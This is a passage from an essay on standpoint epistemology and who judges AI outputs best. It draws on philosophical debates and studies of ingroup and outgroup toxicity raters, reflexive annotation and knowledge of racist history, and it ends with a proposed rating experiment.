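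### More evidence, or better use of it

*Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole, 2023) borrows an idea from the philosophy of disagreement. Two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If both have read the bill and they are equally good at arithmetic, neither has a reason to trust their own answer more. That changes if one of them never looked at the bill or is too drunk to do the arithmetic. In general, one person is better placed than another to answer a question if they have more relevant evidence or reason more competently from it.

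Marginalized people may have more evidence because of what happens to them. A woman can probably judge better than her male colleagues whether their department is sexist, partly because people tend to hide their bigotry around those who aren't its targets. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that stereotypes can inform the people they describe. Someone who keeps hearing that people like them are lazy, and who knows how hard their relatives work, has evidence that the stereotype is false and a reason to look for another explanation. Their employer may never get that evidence, because people sometimes play along with a stereotype to avoid attention.

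Marginalized people may also have a stronger motive to find out how a hierarchy works, since they have more to gain from understanding it, and those who benefit from it can lose by examining it too closely.

People who depend on more powerful people also have to predict how those people will react. W. E. B. Du Bois called the resulting habit of seeing oneself through other people's eyes "double consciousness". Collins's domestic workers had to understand their employers' households, but the employers didn't need to understand the workers' households. A gay user of a platform may learn both how friends use a slur and how a straight moderator is likely to read it, while the moderator can keep the job without learning how the friends use it.

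Better concepts can help with both evidence and reasoning. Toole's example is "colorism", discrimination in favor of lighter skin. Someone who has the concept may notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned ones, while someone without it may notice only that Black actresses appear. This advantage is easier to share than the others because anyone can learn a word, but Toole thinks people can know the term "sexual harassment" and still fail to recognize a case of it.

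All this supports claims about what an experience is like better than claims about how common it is or what causes it. A gay user whose account the platform has closed three times knows a good deal about what losing an account is like, but can't tell from experience whether the platform closes gay users' accounts more often than other people's, or why.

### When one group ignores another

In *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, the philosopher Jingyi Wu (2022) simulated networks of people who learn partly from one another's testimony. The dominant group ignored the marginalized group's testimony or gave it less weight, while the marginalized group took account of everyone's. In the simulations, this difference gave the marginalized group several advantages in knowledge.

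A much simpler calculation than Wu's shows how this can happen. Suppose 11 people each make one independent observation, which points to the right answer 60% of the time. The marginalized members accept the answer that most of the 11 observations support, while the dominant members count only their own group's observations.

| Dominant members | Marginalized members | Dominant group is right | Marginalized group is right |
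|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 73% | 75% |
| 7 | 4 | 71% | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 65% | 75% |

The dominant group does worse the more people it ignores, so a small minority gains little over everyone else in this way. In the calculation, the marginalized group's advantage is also the same on any subject, even the weather, whereas standpoint theorists usually claim an advantage only on subjects connected with marginalization.

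The calculation also assumes that the marginalized group hears what the dominant group has found. If the four marginalized people in the second row can't see the other seven observations and toss a coin to break ties, they are right 65% of the time. The dominant group is right 71% of the time, so it now has the advantage. Judith Rollins's employers talked freely in front of her, but they presumably kept some information from her, such as their bank statements. It is often hard to know which situation a real group is in. Kevin Zollman, commenting on Wu's work in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discusses the general difficulty of deciding when a network model applies to a society.

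### What works against an advantage

People who lack power often lack schooling and information too. A blog post from Cardiff University, *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), lists educational disadvantage among the reasons some oppressed people don't understand their oppression better than others do. People who can't get online, or who work two jobs, may have plenty of relevant experience but little chance to compare it with anyone else's.

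Marginalized people may also accept the beliefs that justify their position. Marxists call this "false consciousness". People who grow up hearing that poverty results from laziness, for example, may blame themselves for being poor. People can also become less motivated to understand their situation. Someone who can't leave a humiliating job may find it easier to believe that the job is fair.

These disadvantages matter more for some questions than for others. Poor schooling is unlikely to stop gay users from recognizing a friendly greeting, but it could easily stop them from working out whether a filter is biased, which takes statistics and access to the platform's records.

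### Whether outsiders can catch up

The philosopher Lidal Dror argued in 2023 that oppressed people tend to know more about how their oppression works, but only because they tend to have more relevant evidence and a stronger motive to understand it. In Dror's view, outsiders can acquire both by reading, doing research, joining a picket line or volunteering with an organization that helps vulnerable women.

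*Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* (Walter and Mossner, 2026) retells Dror's main example. Jane, a white activist, knows practically all the history, statistics and other facts about anti-Black racism in the United States that someone can learn without being Black, but she doesn't know how it feels to be its target. Dror doubts that this leaves her with a worse understanding of how racism operates, because most claims about oppression are about how people are treated. He thinks social scientists and historians who can study oppression systematically are best placed to understand it.

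Dror makes an exception for claims whose truth depends partly on how someone feels. The claim that the friend felt demeaned by the greeting is one example, and the friend knows before anyone else whether it is true. Once the friend tells other people, they have evidence too. The exception gives the advantage to the friend, not to gay people in general. The two gay raters had to guess how the friend felt, as the other eight did, although they may well have guessed better.

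Walter and Mossner think that Jane is missing more than this. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Goldie. Someone knows from the temperature and the ice's thickness that a frozen lake is dangerous, then slips and hears the ice crack. Goldie holds that this person now thinks of the danger in a new way, rather than just having the old thought with fear added.

Walter and Mossner admit that this wouldn't by itself show that feeling makes anyone better at understanding oppression. They also argue from concepts such as sexual harassment. The same remark can be harassment or flirting, depending partly on how its target experiences it, and cases of harassment share no set of outward features. An outsider may learn from other people that groping and catcalling are harassment, but must then decide whether the concept covers a look that lasts a moment too long, or a senior woman's half-joking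 remark about a junior colleague's lips. According to Walter and Mossner, people who have lived with harassment recognize such cases as parts of a pattern that they feel, while outsiders have to extend a checklist one item at a time and will always miss some.

Outsiders also depend on other people to extend the list. Someone who has only read about thin ice can learn more by walking out onto the lake. But if Black people stopped telling Jane about their experiences, she couldn't get the missing knowledge by thinking harder or by living as a Black person. Walter and Mossner conclude that some knowledge of oppression is in principle inaccessible to outsiders.

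One of their examples comes from the writer Julia Serano. Before her gender transition, she knew that men harassed women, but she thought it was a rude expression of sexual interest. Afterward, when men treated her as a woman, she heard the venom in their voices. The case is striking because the same person occupied both positions. But it also fits Dror's view, since her transition gave her many more incidents to learn from as well as new feelings about them.

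The checklist is the least convincing part of the argument. People learn to recognize many things they can't define, and they don't always need the corresponding feelings. Radiologists learn to spot tumors by looking at thousands of scans, and most have never had a tumor. An outsider who had studied thousands of incidents, along with the targets' accounts, might recognize new cases about as well as someone who had lived through a few. The outsider would still have learned from the people affected, so Walter and Mossner are right that outsiders depend on insiders. But a developer who needs raters to recognize harassment can test whether they do without knowing whether they do it by feeling.

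### Ignorance as an excuse

Tilton argues that outsiders can achieve a marginalized group's standpoint as well as collect the facts. Some standpoint theorists have held that only members of the group can achieve its standpoint, and that people without it will miss important truths. Together, these claims imply that outsiders must remain ignorant of something important, however hard they try, which Tilton thinks is clearly false.

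The evidence is a comparison of two white feminists. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller argued that rape was a means of controlling women rather than random violence. Her book was influential, but as Angela Davis pointed out, it drew on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. Gerda Lerner had already criticized that myth in 1972, connecting it with the matching myth that Black women are promiscuous and noting that Black women had seen the connection early. Being white probably made Brownmiller's mistake more likely, but it didn't make it inevitable.

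Tilton also thinks the belief in unavoidable ignorance does political harm. The philosopher Kate Manne wrote mainly about straight, white women in her book on misogyny, explaining that someone in her privileged position would inevitably make a mess of writing about other women. Tilton objects that this kind of modesty makes people look politically aware while excusing them from learning. If they couldn't have known better, nobody can blame them, and the most marginalized people are left to do the work.

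Walter and Mossner reply that a claim can have bad consequences and still be true, and that people who can't learn everything about oppression are still to blame if they don't try to learn what they can. This answers Tilton's political argument. Lerner's example is still a good reply to anyone who thinks outsiders can't understand the important things, but it doesn't refute Walter and Mossner, who claim only that some of the knowledge is out of reach and admit that outsiders can learn a great deal.

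Tilton holds that people achieve standpoints by degrees, through reading, questioning stereotypes and talking with members of the group. In *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?*, Larson (2026) argues that allies must engage in conversation, because both sides can learn from it in a way that they can't if one simply defers to the other. Conversation also helps with a problem that Tilton takes from the philosopher Mariana Ortega, which is that well-meaning white feminists may read and cite a few women of color and mistake a distorted picture for knowledge. They are unlikely to discover the distortion by reading more of the same books.

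### A standpoint as training

If members of a group can lack its standpoint and outsiders can achieve it, a standpoint resembles a skill. Toole compares it with medical expertise. A doctor and a patient may read the same file, which records anxiety, a raised heart rate and a flushed face. The patient thinks of panic attacks, while the doctor suspects high blood pressure. Through training, the doctor has learned finer concepts and what to infer from the symptoms.

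Toole thinks people come to understand oppression through "consciousness-raising", the kind of shared reflection that led women to name sexual harassment. On this account, consciousness-raising is both necessary and sufficient for having a standpoint. Being marginalized is neither, though it gives people some advantages, such as firsthand evidence.

The comparison with medical training makes standpoints less mysterious, but a standpoint can be harder to test. We can check whether medical training works by seeing whether patients recover. Toole says that someone with a feminist standpoint may see sexual harassment where someone else sees harmless flirting. Unless we have some other way to find out which it was, we can't use the case to show that consciousness-raising made anyone's judgment more accurate, rather than just more confident.

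Toole grants that it is hard to say who has achieved a standpoint, but offers a clear example in the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists whose 1977 statement criticized both the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black Nationalist one. Tilton also leaves the question open, adding that it is just as hard to answer for marginalized people as for anyone else. A philosopher can reasonably stop there, but a developer who wants to hire people with a standpoint needs some kind of test.

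### A majority vote or a critical analysis

Liam Kofi Bright worries about who would set that test. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, reports that Bright fears that achieving a standpoint amounts to agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Academics could then dismiss any member of the group who disagreed with them as not having achieved the standpoint yet, and nothing that members said could show that the academics were wrong. Bright (2024), in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, therefore defends a version of the theory without the achievement thesis.

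Bright instead defines a marginalized group's standpoint on a question as whatever would win a majority vote among all its affected members. The vote is hypothetical, so predicting its result requires studying what people in the group say and do. Bright contrasts such study with what Du Bois called "car window sociology", the impressions a visitor forms while passing through a neighborhood. A good leader speaks for the majority's view, much as a union representative would, even when privately disagreeing with it.

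Bright also argues from accuracy, using Condorcet's theorem. Bright thinks oppressed groups often meet conditions like the theorem's on questions that matter to them, so others should often defer to the majority view within those groups.

Kai Milanovich replies that Bright has described a group's opinion, whereas a standpoint is an analysis of how people in a social location come to hold their opinions. Milanovich borrows an example from Toole in which a college asks two students whether its building is accessible. Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair, lists the missing door buttons, while Janie says it seems fine to her. Elsabeth knows more, but Milanovich doesn't think she has a standpoint yet. She might develop one by working with others to understand why the college built it that way, and by noticing that trans students need safe bathrooms too.

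Milanovich also thinks Bright has misunderstood achievement. Achieving a standpoint doesn't mean accepting a fixed doctrine, because people can always revise an analysis, and an analysis that doesn't fit the experience of the group's members has failed. This is a good answer to Bright in principle, but in practice somebody still has to decide whether the analysis fits, and the people who wrote it may not be the best judges.

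### When most of a group accepts a harmful belief

Milanovich cites a case from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan that challenges both views. A woman in rural India has a violent husband. After talking with others in her community, she has come to believe that such violence is a normal and even natural part of relations between men and women.

Suppose a developer is building a health-advice chatbot and wants to know whether it should tell a woman in this position that the violence is natural. The developer asks 100 women from villages like hers, and 70 say yes. By Bright's definition, the majority's answer is the group's standpoint. A developer who deferred to it would record "natural" as the gold label and train the chatbot to repeat it.

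Bright need not accept this result, because the case for deference depends on conditions that fail here. The women learned the belief from one another and from the same traditions, so their votes aren't independent, and most of them are wrong. But the developer can't discover this by counting the votes. The developer would have to investigate where the belief came from, and Milanovich thinks Bright has left out this kind of inquiry.

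On Milanovich's view, the developer would ask how the women came to believe this and who benefits from it. The developer might find that a woman who leaves her husband loses her home and her children, which would help explain why so few leave and why the violence seems unavoidable. Asking these questions is much better than recording the vote. But an overconfident developer could use the same method to dismiss any opinion it disliked. If most gay users wanted a platform to delete reclaimed slurs, the developer could say they had merely absorbed other people's contempt.

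The women are the best witnesses to their own experience, including their injuries and what happens when they complain. But their belief that the beatings are natural is a theory about men and women everywhere, so evidence from places where such violence is rare can count against it. Their feelings may count against it too. Walter and Mossner discuss what the philosopher Alison Jaggar called "outlaw emotions", which are emotions, such as unease at a sexist compliment, that conflict with what people think they should feel. A woman may believe that the beatings are natural and still feel that something is wrong. An account that makes sense of this feeling fits her experience better than her own belief does.

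A gay user who dislikes the slur may have no such conflict. Without evidence of one, the platform should treat the dislike as an ordinary opinion, not a symptom.

The developer could also ask the women to vote after they had met, compared experiences and heard evidence from elsewhere. Bright could accept that as a better vote, and Milanovich as part of achieving a standpoint. The meetings that produced the term "sexual harassment" changed minds in much this way. The risk is that whoever organizes the meetings also chooses the evidence.

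### Choosing evaluators

Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the distinction between standpoints and demographics to hate speech labels. If a majority vote keeps overruling the raters who understand a kind of speech best, adding more raters from the same demographic group won't necessarily help, because the new raters may not have had a chance to develop that understanding. The developer may then miss the understanding it was looking for while feeling confident that it has included the group.

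Suppose a company has 1,000 candidates to judge messages like the greeting, and 80 of them are gay. Suppose also that 60% of the gay candidates often see the slur used affectionately, as do 5% of the others, such as close friends of gay people or volunteers who moderate gay forums. Then 48 gay candidates and 46 others have relevant experience. If the company hires all the gay candidates and nobody else, it gets 32 people without that experience and misses 46 who have it.

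A gay candidate in this pool is still 12 times as likely as another to have the experience. So if the company knows nothing else about them, it should hire the gay candidates. The Cardiff post makes the same point about anyone who wants to learn about oppression. Social location is a proxy for experience, incentives and contact with other knowledgeable people, and it becomes less useful as an inquirer learns about these directly. The company could ask candidates what they have seen, then test them on messages whose meaning the senders and recipients have explained.

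This job may require only experience. Like Elsabeth, a rater can report accurately without having analyzed why things are as they are. But whoever designs the task has to decide what "toxic" means, whether raters see who is speaking, and which mistakes to count, and a person who has thought critically about how platforms treat gay users is more likely to question the usual answers. A developer therefore has more reason to look for a standpoint in the people who write the instructions than in the raters who follow them.

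For work of that kind, Fazelpour and Fleisher's suggestion of community experts and advocacy groups makes sense, but the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò gives a reason to be careful. In an essay for *The Philosopher*, he describes a journalist who offered him a story she had abandoned because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is a professor and hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighborhood she had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

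Táíwò thinks the members of a marginalized group who reach newsrooms and conference rooms usually get there because of ways they differ from the rest of the group. He compares about 112,000 Nigerian Americans with advanced degrees to 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. When people in those rooms defer to someone because of that person's identity, they encourage "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources.

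The staff of an advocacy group might have a well-developed standpoint and still be unrepresentative, because they are people a platform can find, who can attend its meetings and explain themselves in its language. A gay teenager whose only gay friends are online, and who has just lost an account, probably can't do any of this.

Táíwò's alternative to deference is to build ways for people to find things out together, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water source in 2014, a state agency with fifty trained scientists insisted the water was safe. Within a month, residents were reporting that it was discolored and smelled alarming. They knew something was wrong but needed laboratories to prove it, so they joined forces with scientists who had them, handed out sample kits to their neighbors, and exposed the agency's report as false. The official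 who had overseen the change was Black, like many of the residents, so deferring to someone with the right identity would not have helped them.

A platform could do something similar with deleted messages. Users would submit the messages and explain what they meant by them, and independent researchers would check the platform's records to see how often such deletions happened and to whom.

The platform could also check the advocates against the people they speak for, which would address part of Bright's worry. An advocacy group would help write the questions, and the platform would put them to a random sample of gay users, most of whom belong to no organization. Suppose the advocates want to keep greetings like the one in the example, but most of the sample wants to delete them. The sampled users may not have considered how deletion affects the people who use the word, or the advocates may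 like the word more than other gay people do. The platform could show each side the other's reasons and ask again. If many users changed their minds because of facts anyone could check, such as how many people had lost their accounts, that would support the advocates. If few did, the advocates would need better evidence than their own standpoint before telling the platform that most gay users were mistaken.

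## What studies of raters and of knowledge about racism show

Researchers can test some of philosophers' claims about who judges better. Suppose a researcher shows the reclaimed-slur greeting and 99 similar messages to gay and straight raters, and the gay raters call fewer of them toxic. This would show that the two groups judge differently, but to learn whether either judges more accurately, the researcher also needs correct answers that don't come from the raters, such as what each recipient said when the message arrived. To learn whether reflection improves judgment, the researcher would have to randomly assign raters to reflect or do something else, then score everyone against those answers.

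The situated knowledge thesis leads us to expect differences between groups, but a difference alone only weakly supports the epistemic advantage thesis. One group might be right more often, both might be wrong in opposite directions, or they might agree about what each message does but disagree about how bad a message has to be to count as toxic.

### Ingroup and outgroup raters

Several projects from 2023 and 2024 made it easier to look for such differences. DICES, a dataset for judging chatbot safety, and PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences among chatbot answers, recorded who the raters were. NLPositionality looked for design biases in existing datasets and models. Arzberger and colleagues object that datasets like DICES and PRISM attach the same fixed facts, such as age and gender, to everything a person rates, whether or not those facts mattered to the judgment.

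*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) went further by matching raters to the group each post was about. The researchers took 2,520 machine-written statements from the ToxiGen dataset about women and about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote a hostile and a harmless online conversation around each statement. The researchers then removed unconvincing conversations, which left 6,822 posts, including 4,302 with a conversation.

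The study used 828 raters in the United States, who supplied about 40,000 labels. Six raters scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it was to a particular group. Three belonged to that group (ingroup raters) and three did not (outgroup raters). Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

The ingroup and outgroup labels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. When they disagreed, the outgroup usually called the post toxic and the ingroup called it harmless, as with the greeting. This was especially common for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But for posts about Asian people, outgroup raters more often missed harm that ingroup raters saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common.

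However, Munir and colleagues cite evidence that raters are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. So it would be a mistake to assume that outsiders always flag too much or always flag too little.

Some of the 27.5% would probably have arisen even if the groups judged alike, because three people are a small panel. Suppose every rater, whatever their group, independently gives a post its usual label 80% of the time. A majority of three then gives the usual label 89.6% of the time, and two such panels disagree on

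2 × 0.896 × 0.104 ≈ 0.186

or about 19% of posts. This is a realistic level of inconsistency. Suvarna and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. It ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. The raters in my example would score about 0.35 if 40% of the posts were toxic, as in the dataset.

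Chance can't explain why outgroup raters mostly erred by calling posts toxic, since random errors would go both ways equally often. The groups' ratings also differed by more than chance would predict, though only weakly for posts about Latino and Mexican people. The groups seem to judge differently, but the 27.5% probably overstates the difference.

Individuals may also differ more than groups do. Suvarna and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Joni Salminen and others whose title reports that interpretations of online hate vary "by country, but more by individual".

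### Treating one group's labels as correct

Suvarna and colleagues scored three moderation tools, from Google, OpenAI and Meta, against the ingroup labels and found an average accuracy of 63.6%. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so labeling every post harmless would have been about 60% accurate. The best general-purpose model they also tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 69.7%. These systems all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

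The paper suggests that developers' reliance on outgroup labels may have caused the low scores, but its own figures point to another cause. The moderation tools mostly failed by missing toxic posts. If 40% of the test posts were toxic, the scores for OpenAI's tool imply that it caught about a fifth of them. Outgroup raters tended to label too many posts toxic, so a tool that had learned from them should have flagged too many. The test posts themselves may better explain the low scores, because ToxiGen's makers aimed for implicit hostility, which a tool tuned to openly abusive language can easily miss.

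None of these figures show that ingroup raters are more accurate, because Suvarna and colleagues score everything against ingroup labels, which they argue should be the gold standard. Whenever the two groups disagree, the outgroup is wrong by definition. If the researchers had treated the outgroup's labels as correct, the same 27.5% would have counted as ingroup mistakes.

The researchers also trained copies of one model on different labels. The copy trained on ingroup labels was 75.2% accurate, compared with 72.3% for outgroup labels and 74.9% for a majority vote of both groups. They take this as a sign that ingroup labels may be more reliable. But accuracy was measured against other ingroup labels, and a model should do better on a test that resembles its training data, whichever group knows more. The test had 669 posts, so the ingroup copy's lead over the majority-vote copy was about two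 posts.

The choice is defensible. The researchers asked how toxic each post was *to the group*, and if this means "how toxic members of the group find it", then members' answers are the best evidence there is. But the study then needed a good sample of the group, and three people per post are not many. The ingroup raters were also unusual. Of those who rated posts about Jewish people, 90% were men, and of those who rated posts about Black people, 97% were Christian. The researchers could have tested the advantage thesis by asking a large sample of each group what it found toxic, then checking whether other members of the group predicted those answers better than outsiders did.

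### Asking raters to reflect

Arzberger and colleagues studied what happens when raters think about how their own lives affect their judgments, which they call "reflexive annotating". Their 30 crowd workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them. They rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. They then went back over each one, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and wrote a short explanation. Five of the workers later gave hour-long interviews.

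The explanations included details that a fairness score would have hidden. One Black woman thought the beauty advertisement implied that non-white skin was inferior. Another wrote that its promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with how her skin looked. A form that recorded only race and gender would not have distinguished between the two women.

Some workers became more aware of what they didn't know. A white man said he found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities, and a Black woman wrote that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people. One worker first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke perfect English.

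Some participants also found reflection difficult. One man found it emotional to recall how he had tried to fit in as a child, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Others barely engaged, and one wrote only "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to hold back rather than a misunderstanding, but a one-word answer could also result from misunderstanding or haste.

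The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or 16 minutes and £2.40 per text. At that rate, collecting ModelCitizens' 40,000 labels would take more than 10,000 hours and cost about £96,000. Both figures would be lower in practice because workers would describe their backgrounds only once, but reflection on this scale would still be expensive.

A study of 30 people can show that such reasons exist and that some workers will share them, but not how common they are. The task asked workers to connect their judgments to their identities, so it isn't surprising that they did. The worker who noticed the language requirement might have noticed it on any second reading. To find out, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that reread the texts without thinking about identity. They would also have needed an independent way to tell whether the revised judgments were better.

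Standpoint theorists also usually mean reflection that people do together, as when the women who named sexual harassment compared their experiences with one another. These workers reflected alone at their computers. If that did not help, a defender of the achievement thesis could fairly reply that nobody had tested collective reflection.

### A database that applies the theory

Mehner, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output*, used standpoint theory to design a test of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Over six months in 2024, they collected 16,720 prompts and answers. They began with norms based on Haraway's idea of situated knowledge, then wrote prompts to test whether the models followed them. One norm was that a model should disclose its perspective rather than claim to be neutral, so the prompts included "What is your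 standpoint?" and "Are your answers neutral?"

Other prompts tested GPT-4o for stereotypes. In one exercise, it sorted words such as "sister" and "demanding" by gender. In another, it sorted gender and personality words using two letters, each standing for one gender and one trait. The researchers propose comparing how many mistakes it makes when the pairings follow a stereotype and when they reverse it. More mistakes with the reversed pairings would suggest an implicit bias. The researchers also included non-binary people, whom such tests often leave out.

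The researchers state that they are white women who mostly grew up in Germany, and they acknowledge that another theory of justice could have led to a different test. This openness about their values is close to what Harding asks of researchers. But they apply standpoint theory without testing it. If GPT-4o's output describes its answers as neutral, it breaks one of their norms, but that isn't evidence that the norm is right. They also write that every knowing subject has a unique standpoint, and extend this to the model as a metaphor. Under the achievement thesis, what they attribute to GPT-4o is closer to a social location than to a standpoint.

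### The Black history quiz

The best independent check on accuracy comes from psychology. Black Americans tend to see more racism in the United States than white Americans do. The "Marley hypothesis" is that this is partly because Black Americans know more about past racism. The name comes from the line "If you know your history" in Bob Marley's song "Buffalo Soldier".

In the doctoral dissertation *The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity in Perception*, Nelson (2010) tested this with 79 Black and 230 white students. The students took a 30-item quiz on Black history, marking each statement true or false and rating how sure they were. Some statements were true, such as one about the assassination of the civil rights campaigner Medgar Evers. Others were plausible but made up, such as one about a man shot outside his Alabama home for trying to integrate professional football.

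The made-up statements help show whether Black students simply expected racism everywhere. If they had, they would have accepted more of the true statements about racism and more of the made-up ones. The table shows how often students called a statement true with at least moderate confidence.

| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| True statements about racism | 75% | 50% |
| Made-up statements about racism | 30% | 31% |
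| True statements about Black achievements | 64% | 25% |
| Made-up statements about Black achievements | 19% | 15% |

Nelson combined these figures into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone tells true statements from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true statements that the person accepts, and F is the share of false statements that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67. Someone who guesses scores about 0, however suspicious they are. A student who matched the Black students' averages for racism would score 0.67 − (−0.52), or about 1.2, and one who matched the white students' averages would score about 0.5. Nelson calculated d′ for each student and then averaged the scores, which gave 1.44 for the Black students and 0.62 for the white students.

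This is evidence that the Black students were more accurate. But their lead was even larger on statements about achievements, such as inventions, which suggests that they had learned more Black history in general. Nelson points out that Black Americans are more likely to hear about racism from their parents and from Black media, and that many historically Black universities require courses in African American studies.

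In *Learning History, Facing Reality* (American Educator, 2021), the psychologist Phia Salter writes that among 12 high schools, the mostly white ones were less likely to include painful events in their Black History Month displays. So the knowledge that Nelson measured may come largely from what communities teach, and white students could learn most of it too.

### Attempts to repeat the result

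Nelson, Salter and Glenn Adams published the study in 2013 as *The Marley Hypothesis*. The published version compared white students at a midwestern university with Black students at two historically Black universities, so the groups differed in where they studied as well as in race.

In *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by testing Black and white students at the same racially diverse university. The Black students again knew more about past racism, which helped explain why they saw more systemic racism in the present.

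But Strickhouser, Zell and Harris (2018), in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, twice failed to repeat the finding at an institution in another region. The gap in knowledge was much smaller than in the earlier studies and not statistically significant. They suggest the region or the institution might explain this. Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025), in *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, studied 205 people and found that knowledge of voting history helped explain the racial gap in perceptions among people who identified strongly with their race.

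In some places, Black Americans know more about past racism than white Americans do, but researchers can't count on finding this gap everywhere. This variation fits an explanation based on schooling, since what schools teach also varies from place to place. It fits less well with the idea that being a target of racism is enough to give people this knowledge.

Politics also matters. *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022) found that white Republicans knew less about past racism than white Democrats, in two studies with 463 participants. Ramos-Toro and Voytas (2024), in *Historical Narratives and Political Behavior in the US*, surveyed 14,044 people about subjects such as the causes of the Civil War and the legacy of slavery. Views differed more by ideology than by race, especially among white respondents. The survey did not score beliefs as right or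 wrong, but its results are another reason not to treat "white raters" as a single perspective.

### From past racism to present racism

Unlike the quiz, the other half of Nelson's study had no answer key. Students rated 14 possible cases of racism from 1 to 7, according to how far they thought each was due to racism. In one, a server attended to all the white customers before the only customer of color. Others concerned policies, such as universities' decisions to end affirmative action. For policies and other systemic cases, Black students' ratings averaged 5.31 and white students' averaged 3.76.

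Nobody established which of these cases were due to racism, so the ratings show only that the groups differed. Knowledge of history also explained a fairly small part of the gap. Nelson's estimate of the difference associated with race fell by about a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.43, after adjusting for quiz scores. Much of the rest probably comes from other influences, such as personal experience, politics or a wish to think well of one's own group.

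Lessons can change such ratings. Bonam and colleagues found that white Americans acknowledged more systemic racism after learning how government policy had segregated housing. In an experiment in *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products*, people saw more racism in American society after viewing Black history displays from mostly Black schools than after viewing those from mostly white schools. But when Rojas Melo Silva and colleagues taught people about racism in voting policy, white participants who identified strongly as white came to see less racism.

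The researchers measured how much racism people saw, so their results don't show whether the first two are improvements and the third a failure. They may be, since someone who knows more relevant facts is generally in a better position to judge. But a lesson that made people see racism everywhere would also raise the amount they reported. To test accuracy, the researchers would have needed cases with known answers, including some in which racism played no part.

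Such answers are hardest to get where groups disagree most. According to *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, Black and white participants saw similar harm in an overt case, such as a party themed around another culture. In a more ambiguous case involving literature, white participants saw less harm than Black participants did.

### What this means for rating AI outputs

The quiz results apply most directly to checking facts. If a developer wanted people to check a chatbot's answers about American racial history, students like Nelson's Black participants would be less likely to reject a true statement just because it was unfamiliar. They would not necessarily catch more invented events, since both groups accepted about 30% of the made-up statements about racism.

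But they could do so by being more cautious. With a d′ of 1.2, if the Black students had accepted only half of the true statements, as the white students did, they would have accepted about 12% of the made-up ones. The developer could use the Black students' greater knowledge to reduce either the number of true statements rejected or the number of made-up ones accepted, depending on the instructions.

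Group membership would still be a crude way to choose the checkers, and the developer would do better to give everyone the quiz. If the scores in each group followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen white student would outscore a randomly chosen Black student about a quarter of the time.

Historical knowledge can also help with judgments that aren't purely factual. Salter shows students a 2008 *Vogue* cover with the basketball player LeBron James and the model Gisele Bündchen, and many think complaints that it is racist are exaggerated. Salter then shows them a 1917 army poster of a gorilla carrying off a white woman in a similar pose, and the complaints seem less far-fetched. A rater who knew the poster could notice the same resemblance in an AI-generated picture. Other raters could recognize it too once someone had shown them the poster, so the developer might need only one person who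 knew about it and a way for that person to tell the others.

Toxicity ratings are harder to check than quiz answers, because there is no list of messages that historians agree are toxic. But a researcher can still test raters on the factual questions behind the ratings, such as what a sender meant and how a recipient felt.

### An experiment on the advantage thesis

For the reclaimed slur, an experiment could go as follows:

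1. Researchers collect several hundred real messages containing the word from people who agree to take part. They also collect chatbot replies to users who have used it. At the time, each sender privately records what they meant and each recipient records whether they felt demeaned. Some messages are affectionate and some are hostile, and some recipients are gay people who hate the word.
2. The researchers recruit gay and straight raters and test what they already know about how people use the word.
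3. They randomly assign half of each group to meet several times, compare experiences and discuss how platforms treat the word. Two gay volunteers who aren't raters join every meeting, so that straight raters have someone to learn from. The other raters spend the same time discussing an unrelated subject.
4. Every rater then judges the same messages and replies, saying whether the recipient felt demeaned. They also judge insults between rival football fans, as a comparison.
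5. The researchers calculate each rater's d′ from the recipients' own records.

The football insults test whether any advantage gay raters have is specific to the slur. If they did better on both sets, they might just be more careful readers.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Without the meetings, gay raters do better on the slur but not on football | Social location brings an advantage on this subject |
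| The gap disappears among raters who did equally well on the earlier test | Knowledge that outsiders can acquire explains the advantage |
| The meetings improve gay raters' scores on the slur | Shared reflection adds something to social location, as the achievement thesis implies |
| The meetings improve straight raters' scores just as much | Outsiders can gain much of the same understanding |

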